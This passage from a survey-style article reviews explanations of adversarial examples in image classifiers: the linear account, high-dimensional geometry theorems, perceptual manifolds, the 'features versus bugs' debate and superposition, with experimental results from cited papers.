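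For a linear classifier, the step is exact. A linear model that told threes from sevens with an error rate of 1.6% misclassified 99% of them after a step with ε = 0.25. The same step made a neural network trained on all ten digits misclassify 89.4% of images, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. In the paper's best-known picture, a much smaller step changes how GoogLeNet, a leading image network of the time, classifies a photograph of a panda. No pixel value changes by more than about the smallest difference an ordinary image file can store.

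Goodfellow and colleagues also used linearity to explain transfer, in which an adversarial example made for one model also fools another. Models trained on the same task learn similar weights, so a change in one direction can cause errors in several of them. When a neural network and a linear classifier both misclassified a digit altered to fool the network, they gave the same wrong answer 84.6% of the time. The neural network and a radial basis function network, which makes confident predictions only near particular points in image space, agreed on only 54.3% of their shared errors. Shared linear behaviour seems to explain much, but not all, of transfer.

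### Where the linear account falls short

Attacks that take many small steps, recomputing the gradient after each, work better than attacks that take a single step. If a network were exactly linear across the whole range of allowed changes, its gradient would be the same everywhere and one step would be enough. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) take the advantage of many-step attacks as a sign that local non-linearity matters too.

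*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) directly tested the basic assumption of the linear account. Many networks divide the input space into a huge number of regions and are exactly linear within each one. The path from an image to its adversarial version crossed many of these regions, and paths in the gradient sign direction tended to cross more than random paths did. The paper concludes that this falsifies the assumption. The result does rule out exact linearity, but a path can cross many regions whose slopes are nearly the same. If the slopes changed completely along the way, the one-step attack would not succeed as often as it does.

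The bigger gap is that the account explains how an attacker can exploit a sum of many weak cues, but not why training produces such a sum. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that a deep network, unlike a linear model, can represent a function that resists small changes. The brightness example raises the same question, because its classes were far apart. The classes of real images may not be far apart, in which case no training method could keep every image away from a boundary.

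### Proofs that some fragility is unavoidable

Several researchers have proved theorems of this kind. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (2018), Gilmer, Metz and colleagues invented a task simple enough to analyse completely. Each input is a point in 500 dimensions that lies on one of two spheres with the same centre and radii of 1 and 1.3, and the classifier has to tell which sphere the point is on.

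A network trained on 50 million points made no errors on 20 million new ones. A gradient search then started from random points on the inner sphere and moved only along that sphere, so that the correct answer could not change. It found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from the starting points. For comparison, the two closest of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. With fewer than 100 dimensions, the search found no errors.

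The reason is that in 500 dimensions nearly all of a sphere's surface lies close to any equator. A random point on a sphere of radius 1 is typically only about 0.045 above or below it. Suppose that a classifier errs on 1% of the inner sphere and that all these errors sit together in a cap around one pole, which keeps them as far from the other points as possible. To cover 1% of the surface, the cap has to reach down to a height of only about 0.10, so a typical point is about 0.10 away from an error. Gilmer and colleagues proved that for any classifier with accuracy p on n-dimensional spheres, the average distance to the nearest error is at most of the order of

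Φ⁻¹(p) / √n

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point, in standard deviations from the mean, below which a share p of a bell curve lies. Cutting the error rate from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 million raises this limit only from about 0.10 to 0.23.

This theorem applies only to classifiers that make errors, and the sphere task can be solved perfectly, for example by measuring a point's distance from the centre. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) gives another robust method, based on the distances between points, which are typically larger on the outer sphere. Gilmer and colleagues also built a network whose boundary is always an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere, and with enough data it learned the task perfectly. But when they started this network at a perfect solution and continued to train it, its average loss fell further and adversarial examples appeared within 1,000 steps. In this case,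 minimising the training objective moved the network away from a robust solution.

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved a result that covers even perfect classifiers. Their images fill a cube with one dimension for each input value. They assume that the probability density of a class is nowhere more than U times what it would be if the class were spread evenly over the cube, and that the classifier assigns the class to at most half of the cube. Then a random image from the class is either misclassified already or within a distance ε of a point with another label, with a probability of at least

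1 − U × exp(−πε²) / (2πε)

Distance here means Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If ten classes shared the cube equally and each was spread evenly over its part, U would be 10. With ε = 1, at least 93% of images would be misclassified or within a distance of 1 of a point with a different label. In a CIFAR-10 image, a distance of 1 amounts to moving each value by fewer than 5 of its 255 steps. The proof uses the fact that nearly every point in a high-dimensional cube is close to any region that fills half the volume.

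The guarantee is much weaker for the usual test, which limits the change to each value separately. At ε = 8/255 the formula gives a number below zero, which means that it guarantees nothing. (A tighter version helps in some cases.)

Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, instead assumed that all the data come from a smooth generative model. Such a model is a program that turns a list of random numbers into an image, and a small change to the numbers makes only a small change to the image. Fawzi and colleagues derived limits on how robust any classifier can be on such data and proved that some perturbations transfer between classifiers. The limits depend on how smooth the model is and how many random numbers it starts from.

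### Do photographs meet the assumptions?

Neighbouring pixels in real images usually have similar colours, so these images occupy a tiny part of the cube instead of spreading evenly over it, and U can be extremely large. *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) shows that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class has nearly all of its probability in a very small volume that shrinks exponentially as the number of dimensions grows.

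Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, checked whether photographs meet this condition. For classes of vegetable seed pictures, food pictures and AI-generated images, they estimated the volume of the smallest box that was aligned with the main directions of variation and held every image in the class. At 32 by 32 pixels, the box for an average seed class filled about 10⁻¹⁰⁶⁷ of the cube, and the fraction was smaller at higher resolutions.

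These estimates are rough, because the researchers had only a few hundred original images for many classes and made dozens of altered copies of each. But the exponent would have to be thousands of times smaller before Shafahi and colleagues' formula guaranteed anything about attacks of realistic size. The formula above includes Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues' correction to the published exponent. A small volume does not prove that a robust classifier exists, since the classes must also be far enough apart, and nobody knows how to test that for natural images.

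The sphere theorem also leaves room for much greater robustness on real data. For handwritten digits, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covered 1% of the images and was an average distance of 6.59 from them. An ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of 1.3, so in principle it could have been about five times as robust without being more accurate. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) likewise treats the sphere result as a warning about geometry, not a proof that robustness on real images is impossible.

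Human vision is another reason to doubt that the theorems explain much. The theorems apply to any rule that assigns labels to images, including a person's judgement, and people do not mistake a dog for a ship when each value moves by 3%. Either natural images violate the theorems' assumptions or human vision has weak spots that nobody has found. Researchers cannot compute gradients through a brain, so they have not searched for them as thoroughly in people as in networks, but people do resist the changes that fool networks.

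Even so, larger images are easier to attack in practice. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues trained 192 networks, including some with defences, on the same pictures at four resolutions. For the most robust network at each resolution, they measured the mean squared change needed to fool it on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. The change needed at 400 by 400 pixels was about 6 times smaller than at 64 by 64 for the food images, and over 20 times smaller for the AI-generated images. They do not establish whether the geometry, the data or the networks cause this.

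An experiment by Shafahi and colleagues suggests that a large number of dimensions does not by itself make a model easy to fool. They enlarged images of handwritten digits by replacing each pixel with a square block of identical pixels. This adds dimensions but no information, and they proved that the best achievable robustness stays the same relative to the size of the image. Ordinarily trained networks still became much easier to fool, so the weakness must come from the training. They also compared enlarged digits, which have 3,136 values, with CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072. The CIFAR-10 networks were far more fragile, even after training against attacks. The researchers think the greater variety of CIFAR-10 images is at least partly responsible. They call the question of whether adversarial examples are inevitable "ill-posed", because the answer depends on the data, the attacker and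 the way of measuring change.

### Perceptual manifolds

Salvatore and colleagues propose that what matters is neither the number of input values nor the variety of the photographs, but the set of all images that a network confidently assigns to a class. They call this set the network's perceptual manifold for the class:

{ x in [0,1]ᴰ : p(c | x) > 0.9 }

D is the number of input values, and p(c | x) is the probability the network gives to class c for image x. The perceptual manifold for "cat" contains many photographs of cats and anything else the network labels "cat" with over 90% confidence, which can include a great deal. In an earlier experiment, Goodfellow and colleagues fed random noise to a network trained on digits, and it gave one of the digits a probability above 50% in 98.35% of cases.

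To sample a perceptual manifold, Salvatore and colleagues start with an image of random static and change it step by step in the direction that raises the probability of "cat". After each step they clip the pixel values to the range from 0 to 1, and they stop when the probability passes 90%. They repeat this up to a million times, starting from different static each time.

They then estimate how many dimensions the samples occupy. Their main measure, the participation ratio, uses the variances λ₁ to λ_D of the samples along their principal directions, which are the independent directions in which they vary:

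(λ₁ + … + λ_D)² / (λ₁² + … + λ_D²)

The ratio is 10 if the samples vary equally in 10 directions and not at all in the others, and 3,072 if they vary equally in all 3,072. A second measure compares each sample's distances to its two nearest neighbours. For perceptual manifolds, it gives only a lower bound on the dimension, because a reliable estimate would need far more samples.

The participation ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072 for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with 0% robust accuracy, and about 10 for real photographs of a single class. The second measure gave about 20 for the photographs. On ImageNet, an ordinary network's manifolds had over 130,000 of 150,528 possible dimensions, while the photographs again had about 20. Salvatore and colleagues call this gap "exponential misalignment" because volume typically grows exponentially with dimension. Networks confidently label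 as "cat" vast numbers of images that no person would.

They argue that a set which extends in almost every direction must pass close to almost every image, including photographs of dogs. To make this precise, they model the perceptual manifold as an ellipsoid with d dimensions, placed at random in the D-dimensional cube. The expected squared distance from a random image to it is about

(D − d)/6 + max{0, √(d/6) − R}²

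R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. The first term comes from the D − d directions in which the ellipsoid has no extent. The squared difference between two random values between 0 and 1 averages 1/6, so each of these directions adds 1/6. The second term is the distance left in the other directions if the ellipsoid doesn't reach far enough. With D = 3,072, the first term is about 509 when d is 20 and 2 when d is 3,060. In simulations, the total fell from about 500 for flat ellipsoids to about 50 for full-dimensional ones.

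The formula also shows that a set must be wide as well as high-dimensional to be close to a random image. A ball of radius 1 that extends in all 3,072 dimensions has a first term of zero, but its squared distance from a random image is still about 468. Even a squared distance of 50 is much more than an attacker needs, since changing every value by 8/255 gives a squared distance of only about 3. The model shows how high dimension can bring a class closer, but it does not reproduce how close real adversarial examples are.

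CLIP, a vision-language model, has the same kind of perceptual manifold, although it learned from captions instead of fixed labels. Salvatore and colleagues collected images that scored at least 0.6 for their match with a caption, while ordinary photographs score about 0.3. All the collected images looked like static. For the caption "a photo of a bedroom", their participation ratio was over 135,000 out of a possible 150,528, and it was nearly the same for a meaningless string of letters.

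### Does high dimension cause the fragility?

If high dimension makes networks fragile, more robust networks should have perceptual manifolds with fewer dimensions. Salvatore and colleagues found this trend across 18 CIFAR-10 networks with robust accuracies from 0% to over 70%, although nobody had trained the networks to reduce the dimension. Random images were also farther from the manifolds with fewer dimensions, as were real photographs, though the photographs were slightly closer than the random images. The manifolds of the most robust networks still had a participation ratio (a measure of dimension) of about 250, many times that of real photographs.

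In one of these networks, with a robust accuracy of 71%, the manifolds for deer, dog and horse had ratios between 80 and 140, and some of the samples were recognisable as those animals. This suggests that the measure captures something real about what a network has learned. But a network can evidently become much more robust while its perceptual manifolds remain very large. One network with a robust accuracy of 43% still had a ratio of 3,016 for frogs, nearly the maximum, and its lowest ratio for any class was 1,397.

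The way the samples are made may also account for part of the trend. Random static varies about equally in every direction, so its participation ratio is close to 3,072. A slight change to the static is enough to make a fragile network predict "cat", so the finished samples are still mostly static and their ratio must be high. With a robust network, the search must change the image much more, which leaves more room for the samples to become alike. The ratio therefore partly measures how far an image must move to change class, which makes its correlation with robustness less surprising than it first appears.

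An earlier study, with two of the same researchers, found a link in the opposite direction: networks whose classes had more dimensions coped better with random noise and with common image corruptions. Fort, Cubuk and colleagues (2022), in *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?*, measured a class's dimensions by cutting random flat slices through the space of CIFAR-10 images and searching each slice for an image that the network assigned to that class. If even slices with few dimensions usually contain one, the class must extend in nearly every direction. By this measure, all the classes of a well-trained network had over 3,000 dimensions. Wider networks and networks trained on more images had higher-dimensional classes.

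Both findings can be true, because Fort and colleagues measured dimension differently and tested robustness to random damage, not to attacks. But high dimension cannot simply be a defect if it often accompanies better performance.

Salvatore and colleagues conclude that networks cannot become fully robust until their perceptual manifolds have about as few dimensions as human concepts. Their evidence also fits other explanations. Most of the robust networks had trained on images altered by an attack. This training pushes the boundaries between classes away from the training images and could lower the dimension as a side effect. A better test would be to train networks to have lower-dimensional perceptual manifolds without showing them attacked images, and then attack the networks.

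## Do adversarial perturbations exploit errors in the model or real patterns in the data?

A small change can reverse a prediction by shifting thousands of weak cues in the same direction. These cues could be errors, picked up by accident in training and unrelated to what the image shows, or real patterns that people don't notice but that help a network classify ordinary photographs. The difference matters for defence, because better training should remove errors, but a network that stops using a real pattern may lose accuracy.

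Earlier researchers mostly suspected errors in the model, which they attributed to high-dimensional inputs or chance fluctuations in the training data. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that many perturbations exploit real patterns in the data. They call adversarial vulnerability "a fundamental consequence of the dominant supervised learning paradigm". Training only for accuracy does not favor a dog's ears over a faint texture that predicts "dog" equally well.

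### Useful features that an attacker can reverse

Ilyas and colleagues give their definitions for two classes, with a label y of +1 or −1. A feature is any function f that turns an input into a number, for example a measure of how furry an image looks. They rescale it to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 over the data distribution. The feature is ρ-useful, for a positive number ρ, if it goes with the label on average:

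E[ y × f(x) ] ≥ ρ

It is γ-robustly useful, for a positive number γ, if it still goes with the label after an opponent has picked the worst allowed change for each input:

E[ min over allowed δ of y × f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ

Before an attack, a useful non-robust feature has a clearly positive average correlation with the correct label. The attack makes that average negative, so the feature becomes evidence for the wrong class.

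Suppose that each of the 3,072 values in an image is on average 0.01 above mid-grey for one class and 0.01 below it for the other, with independent noise of standard deviation 0.25. A single value identifies the class only 51.6% of the time, but the sum of all the values identifies it 98.7% of the time. The sum has a usefulness of 0.91, where 1 is the maximum. An attacker who may shift every value by 8/255, or about 0.031, can reverse the average difference of 0.01 from mid-grey. The sum then gives the right class for about one image in a million, and its usefulness falls to −1.95.

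For a feature that is a weighted sum, the attack subtracts the shift it would cause in a linear classifier's score, divided by s, the standard deviation of the sum:

usefulness under attack = usefulness − ε × (|a₁| + … + |aₙ|) / s

Here a₁ to aₙ are the weights. In the example, the attack subtracts 2.86. In *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, Goh (2019) derived a general version of this formula and applied it to photographs of trucks and frogs from CIFAR-10. He split the images into independent patterns, from coarse to fine. The fine patterns were less robust but also less useful, and no single pattern was both useful and non-robust. He got a useful, non-robust feature by adding many fragile patterns that were each nearly useless. Such a sum is accurate, which may be why training produces the sums of weak cues that Goodfellow and colleagues showed how to attack.

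Non-robust features differ from shortcuts, which can be robust. For example, the grass behind a cow is a shortcut, but it is robust because a 3% change to the image cannot turn grass into sand.

### A dataset that makes ordinary training more robust

If non-robust features cause the fragility, ordinary training on images without them should produce a robust network. Nobody can identify these features in a photograph by hand, so Ilyas and colleagues used an adversarially trained network to filter them out, assuming it relied mainly on robust features.

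For each training image x, they started from another training image, chosen at random, and altered its pixels in 1,000 steps of gradient descent. The aim was to make the robust network respond to it as it responded to x. More exactly, they minimised

‖g(x′) − g(x)‖

where x′ is the image under construction and g is the output of the network's second-to-last layer, from which the last layer computes the class. They gave the finished image the label of x. Any traces of the random starting image don't help to predict this label. As a control, they built a second dataset in the same way with an ordinary network as the filter.

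They then trained new networks in the ordinary way on each dataset and tested them on the original CIFAR-10 test images. The attacker could change each image by a Euclidean distance of up to 0.25 or 0.5. A distance of 0.5 is equivalent to changing every color value in the image by about 2.3 on a scale from 0 to 255.

| Training method and images | No attack | Length 0.25 | Length 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
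| Ordinary, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary, filtered by an ordinary network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary, filtered by a robust network | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |

At the smaller limit, ordinary training on the original images gave a robust accuracy of 4.49%, while the same procedure on the filtered images gave 48.20%. Ordinary training therefore doesn't produce a fragile network from every dataset. But the filtered images recovered only part of the robustness of adversarial training, and making them required a network that had already been trained to be robust. Some of the shortfall comes from the unnatural look of the filtered images, since robust accuracy at the smaller limit was about 62% when the test images were filtered in the same way.

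### Learning from images that look mislabelled

The paper's best-known experiment tests whether non-robust features are enough to learn from. Ilyas and colleagues altered each training image until an ordinary network assigned it to a chosen target class, then labeled the image with that class. They limited each alteration to a length of 0.5. To a person, the new dataset looks like slightly noisy photographs with wrong labels. The researchers trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on ordinary photographs with the correct labels.

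One version of the experiment used random target classes. The other always used the next class on the list, so every dog was labelled "frog" and every frog "horse". The network trained on random targets scored 63.3% on the CIFAR-10 test set, and the one trained on fixed targets scored 43.7%. Guessing gives 10%, and normal training gave 95.3%. On a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes, the scores were 87.9% and 64.4%, against 96.6% for normal training. If the perturbations had exploited only quirks of the original network, the new networks would have learned nothing that works on ordinary photographs.

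The lower score, from fixed targets, is the stronger evidence. Suppose a robust feature, such as the shape of the head, is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attacker can shift it by 0.1. With random labels, the shape at first has no connection with the label. But the perturbation adds 0.1 to the shape value of every image labelled "cat" and subtracts 0.1 from that of every image labelled "dog", so a network can learn the correct rule from this robust feature. With fixed targets, every image labelled "cat" is really a dog with a value of −0.9, and every image labelled "dog" is really a cat with a value of +0.9. A network that learns from the shape will therefore call ordinary cats dogs. To score well on the test set, a network must use something else, and only the perturbation connects the image to its assigned label in a way that also holds for ordinary images.

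Ilyas and colleagues also tested which patterns the network had learned by shifting the label of each test photograph to the next class. A network that had learned the visible shapes would predict the shifted labels, but this one matched them only 16.2% of the time, compared with 43.7% for the true labels. When they made the perturbations with a robust network instead, the result reversed, and the predictions matched the shifted labels 65.5% of the time and the true labels 5.8% of the time.

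Shared features would also explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks. Two networks that learn from the same kind of images should find many of the same predictive patterns, so a perturbation that reverses one of these patterns should mislead both. This fits the finding by Szegedy and colleagues that adversarial examples transferred between networks trained on separate halves of MNIST. Ilyas and colleagues tested the idea by training five network designs on fixed-target images made with one network. The designs that learned more from these images were also fooled more often by the original network's adversarial examples. Five designs are too few to be conclusive, but a theory of purely random errors would not predict this correlation.

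Ilyas and colleagues also proved results consistent with their account for two classes that each follow a Gaussian distribution in many dimensions. The best classifier measures a change relative to how much the data naturally vary in that direction. Where the data vary by only 0.01, a shift of 0.05 is five times the usual variation, yet it can easily fit within an attacker's limit on Euclidean length. They showed that, for a fixed total amount of variation, an attack adds the least loss when the data vary equally in every direction. They therefore describe adversarial examples as a human phenomenon, because people choose which changes count as small, and their measure may not match how the data vary.

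### Objections from the published discussion

The online journal Distill published six comments on the paper. *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer et al., 2019), which introduces them, reports that two commentators, Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, were sceptical at first but independently reproduced the experiments with relabelled images, and that no attempt at replication failed.

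Leakage from robust features was a problem for the random-target version. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) trained a linear classifier on only ten features, all provably robust. Trained on the random-target images, it scored 23.5% on the ordinary test set. Because the classifier was so simple, more complex robust features may account for more of the 63.3%. (Goh compares his figure with 88%, but that was the score on the ImageNet images.) Trained on the fixed-target images, the classifier scored 6.81%, which is worse than guessing. Goh concluded that non-robust features plausibly account for most of the accuracy in that version.

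Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, asked whether an attacker needs real patterns at all. He trained a target network f and ten more networks of the same design, f₁ to f₁₀, from different random starting points. He then searched for perturbations that fooled the target network but not the others, by minimising

loss(f(x + δ), target class) + average of loss(fᵢ(x + δ), true class)

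When each pixel value could change by up to 8/255, these perturbations fooled the target network 98.6% of the time, but they fooled a newly trained network not used in the search only 0.8% of the time. An ordinary many-step attack succeeded 99.6% of the time and transferred 52.1% of the time. Other networks also learned nothing useful from the new perturbations. When Nakkiran repeated the fixed-target experiment with them, the network trained on them scored 2.5% on the true labels and 75.9% on the shifted ones, so it had learned the shifted labels, such as "frog" for images of dogs.

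Purely model-specific errors therefore exist close to ordinary photographs, although a standard attack doesn't usually find them. Nakkiran's results for the standard attack also weaken one of the original conclusions. Ilyas and colleagues had found that their network relied more on the non-robust features than on the visible shapes, by 43.7% to 16.2%. With a limit of 8/255 per value, Nakkiran's network scored 23.7% on the true labels and 40.4% on the shifted ones, so the non-robust features were still clearly useful, but the visible shapes had more influence. The balance between the two evidently depends on the attack or the network.

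Nakkiran also invented a task in which the fragility comes from overfitting. The images are all black or all white, with a little noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. On a scale from −1 for black to +1 for white, a simple rule based on brightness withstands changes of up to 0.9 per pixel value. Nakkiran trained a network on 10,000 of these images until it had fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones. A change of 0.01 was enough to flip its answer on almost every test image, because fitting the wrong labels had required its output to change very steeply between very similar images. The network was robust if training stopped after a single pass through the data, or if all the labels were correct.

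Both critics also objected to the definition of a non-robust feature. Goh pointed out that mixing a robust, useful feature with a fragile, useless one can produce a feature that formally counts as useful and non-robust. For example, a classifier might combine the colour of the sky and a meaningless fine pattern into one feature. This feature predicts the label because of the colour, but an attacker can reverse it by changing the pattern. Nakkiran called the definition vacuous because every data distribution has features that satisfy it.

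The original team replied in Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), *Discussion and Author Responses*. They accepted that the definition needs work, but argued that mixtures of Goh's kind could not explain the fixed-target result. With such a mixture, the perturbation would reverse only the useless part, so the new network would connect the useful part with the wrong class and fail on ordinary photographs. They also accepted that adversarial examples can be errors, but argued that removing the errors will not remove the vulnerability, since an attacker can still reverse useful features. Changing the data alone can make a network more robust, but they did not mean that the data are the only cause, because a pattern in the data can be learnable only by certain kinds of network.

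Another commentator, Eric Wallace, showed that networks can also learn from other kinds of wrong labels, such as the mistakes a model makes on its training images. His result could mean that the new network in the relabelling experiments merely copies the old one. Engstrom and colleagues agreed that it copies features, but pointed out that those features must work on ordinary photographs, or the new network would fail the test. This reply seems right, but it makes part of the result less surprising, because a network with 95% accuracy must have learned some useful patterns. It is still surprising that a change too small to notice can carry enough of those patterns to train another network.

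### How often attacks find each kind

*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a standard attack relies on each kind of weakness. The paper uses the term "adversarial bug" only for an adversarial example that exploits a blind spot in one particular set of weights without adding or removing features of the data.

To tell the two kinds apart, they trained four more copies of the attacked network from different random starting points and averaged their predictions. They measured how much the averaged prediction changed between the original and altered images, then divided that by the typical difference in prediction between ordinary images from the two classes. A score of 1 means the alteration changes the other networks' predictions as much as a real change of class would. A score near 0 means their predictions barely change, which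 suggests a bug. The table shows what share of successful attacks on CIFAR-10 networks scored below 0.10.

| Limit per value | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | not reported |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | not reported |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 42.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 36.6% |
| 16/255 | not reported | 24.5% |
| 32/255 | not reported | 3.5% |

Whether adversarial examples are errors or features thus depends heavily on how much the attacker may change the image. At the usual limit of 8/255, almost no successful attacks on an ordinary network looked like bugs, while at 1/255 most did. Reaching a blind spot in the model apparently often takes a smaller change than reversing a feature of the data, but attacks tend to use the features once the limit is large enough to reach them.

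Simple edits to an image also undo bugs more often than they undo standard attacks. Crawford and colleagues flipped, cropped, slightly rotated and recoloured some adversarial images. Those from a standard attack kept their wrong label 95.1% of the time, while 85.7% of those designed not to transfer went back to the correct label. A training method called sharpness-aware minimisation, which looks for parameters that still work after small changes to them, reduced the share of bugs at 1/255 from 64.3% to 27.8%. But it did not increase the size of the change an attacker needed to alter the data features. The two weaknesses can therefore respond to different remedies.

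The test relies on the assumption that a perturbation which affects several networks must involve a pattern in the data. But Crawford and colleagues used the same design and training method for all five networks, so the networks could share an error instead. The relabelling experiments make this less likely as a general explanation. In the replication, training on random targets gave 62.0% accuracy and training on fixed targets gave 33.4%, reasonably close to the 2019 results. With perturbations designed not to transfer, accuracy fell to 11.3% and 7.8%, about the level of guessing.

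### The robust dataset under larger changes

Crawford and colleagues also rebuilt the dataset filtered by a robust network. An ordinary network trained on it had a robust accuracy of only 2.0% at ε = 8/255, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training. The attacker had much more freedom than in the 2019 experiment, so this doesn't necessarily contradict the earlier result. Changing all 3,072 values by 8/255 gives a perturbation with a Euclidean length of 1.74, about three and a half times the larger limit used by Ilyas and colleagues. Changing them all by 3/255 gives a length of 0.65, and at ε = 3/255 the network's robust accuracy was 42.2%.

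The two limits can't be converted exactly, because a limit on total length allows a large change to a few pixels and a limit per value does not. The robust networks used as filters were also trained against different attacks. So the 2.0% does not refute the earlier experiment, which already showed a large gap between 21.85% for the filtered images and 70.90% for adversarial training at a length of 0.5. The newer result does show that little of the robustness remains under a stronger attack.

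Crawford and colleagues tested and mostly rejected one possible explanation, that the filtered images contain only robust features but give no protection against bugs. At 8/255, only 9.6% of the successful attacks on the new network scored below 0.10, so nearly all appeared to use data features. They then used the new network itself as a filter to see what it had learned. The resulting images looked much more like those made with an ordinary network than those made with a robust one.

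Their explanation is that a robust feature can be built out of many non-robust ones. A robust network may combine them so that no small change overturns the combined result, but an ordinary network trained on the same images can use the fragile parts differently. This limits how much of the vulnerability the data can explain. Ilyas and colleagues wrote that vulnerability is mainly a property of the dataset, but a dataset apparently cannot ensure that a network processes its images robustly.

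It is also hard to say whether non-robust features are "real" patterns. Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, distinguishes patterns in the world that people happen not to see from artefacts of the method that detects them. A lens flare in a photograph, for example, is a good sign of a bright light, but the streak is not in the scene itself. A non-robust feature could likewise predict the label while being partly a product of how networks process images. Test accuracy cannot distinguish these possibilities, because an artefact that appears every time is as useful for prediction as a property of the object.

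### Medical images and features that mislead

Most of this evidence comes from everyday photographs, but non-robust features are also useful in medical images. *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images* (Mouton, Rabe and colleagues, 2026) repeated the relabelling experiment on five collections of small images, including tissue samples and chest X-rays. It limited changes to each pixel value to 4/255 and measured balanced accuracy, which gives every class equal weight. Networks trained only on the relabelled images scored 59.24% on tissue samples, where guessing gives 11%, and 81.62% on pneumonia X-rays, compared with 50% for guessing.

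The experiment used only random targets, so some of this accuracy may come from robust features, as Goh found for CIFAR-10. The scores are well above chance, but measuring how much is due to non-robust features alone would require a fixed-target version.

Mouton and colleagues also tested the networks on images that were blurred, compressed or otherwise degraded, but not attacked. On eye scans, the ordinary network's accuracy fell from 82.90% to 27.72%. An adversarially trained network was less accurate on clean scans, at 72.60%, but scored 60.90% on degraded ones. The adversarially trained network had the same advantage in four of the five image collections, all except the pneumonia X-rays. Features that an attacker can reverse may therefore also be fragile without an attack, although ordinary training with degraded images might have narrowed the gap between the two networks.

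A feature that is useful on average can still lead a model to the wrong label for a particular image. *Natural Jammers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary and adversarially trained networks on 50,000 unaltered ImageNet photographs. In one pair, the ordinary network alone was right on 10.0% of the photographs, and the adversarially trained network alone was right on 4.3%. When the researchers removed fine detail from the photographs in that 4.3%, the ordinary network got 31.8% of them right.

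They conclude that fine, non-robust patterns had misled the ordinary network. But any two networks disagree on some images, and the ordinary network scored zero on this group by definition, so no change to the images could lower its score. In a stronger test, transplanting the fine detail onto other photographs reproduced the original error in only 0.17% of cases. Whatever misled the network depended on the rest of the image, and was not a "cat" or "ship" pattern that works in any image.

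### Too many features in too few dimensions

Another explanation concerns how a network stores what it has learned. Many researchers think that a network represents each concept it has learned, such as fur or wheels, as a direction in the space of its internal activations. These concepts are also called features, although here the word refers to something inside the network rather than to a function of the input. A space with 500 dimensions has room for only 500 directions at right angles to one another, but a network can store many more features if their directions overlap a little, which researchers call superposition.

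Because of the overlap, features interfere. If feature i is active with strength aᵢ and has the direction vᵢ, of length 1, the network's reading of feature j is

aⱼ + sum over i ≠ j of aᵢ × (vᵢ · vⱼ)

The product vᵢ · vⱼ measures the overlap between two directions and is zero when they are at right angles. An ordinary image activates only a few features, so the second term is usually small, but an attacker can activate hundreds at once. Suppose 400 features each overlap with "frog" by 0.05 and the attacker raises each of them by 0.05. Each adds 0.0025 to the reading for "frog", so together they add 1, as much as a fully active frog feature. Thousands of tiny pixel changes add up in the same way, but here the weak effects come from how the network stores its features.

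Gorton and Lewis (2025) suggest in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples. They tested the idea on small networks that had to compress 100 input features into 20 internal dimensions and then reconstruct them. These networks use more superposition when each feature is active less often, because the features then rarely interfere. They varied this frequency across 30 networks and attacked each one. Networks with more superposition were generally more vulnerable, though vulnerability dipped where the features formed opposite pairs.

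They then tried the reverse, using adversarial training to make the small networks more robust, and found that it also reduced the number of features the networks stored per dimension. In one comparison, the average interference between features was about twice as high in the ordinary network as in the robust one. So, at least in these toy networks, changing either robustness or the number of features per dimension changed the other. The first experiment varied how often features were active, which also changes the data and could affect robustness on its own. But the second experiment compared networks with the same data and found the same relationship.

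The evidence from a real image network, ResNet-18, is weaker, because nobody knows how to set the amount of superposition in such a network. Gorton and Lewis instead estimated superposition indirectly in versions with different levels of adversarial training. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that reconstructs the first one's activations from a small number of active features. The reconstructions were more accurate for the more robust versions, as expected if those versions have less superposition. But a robust network's activations could also be easier to reconstruct for another reason, such as varying in simpler ways. A many-step attack raised the average number of active features in the last stage of the network from 126 to 351, which is consistent with interference, but the one-step gradient sign attack left the number almost unchanged at 128.

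Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, make a more cautious claim. They hold that superposition is enough to cause vulnerability but not necessary for it. For a simple linear network that has to squeeze its classes into fewer dimensions, they derived the change that most effectively moves an input from class j to class k:

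δ ∝ Wᵀ(wₖ − wⱼ)

W is the matrix that compresses the input, and wⱼ and wₖ are the directions the network uses to read the two classes. A standard attack found perturbations that closely matched this formula, with a cosine similarity between 0.92 and 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match and random changes gave 0. A close match is expected, since in a linear network the formula is the gradient that the attack follows. The result on transfer is more informative. As the features in two networks became more similarly arranged, the share of attacks that transferred rose from 5% to 98%.

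### What the accounts predict

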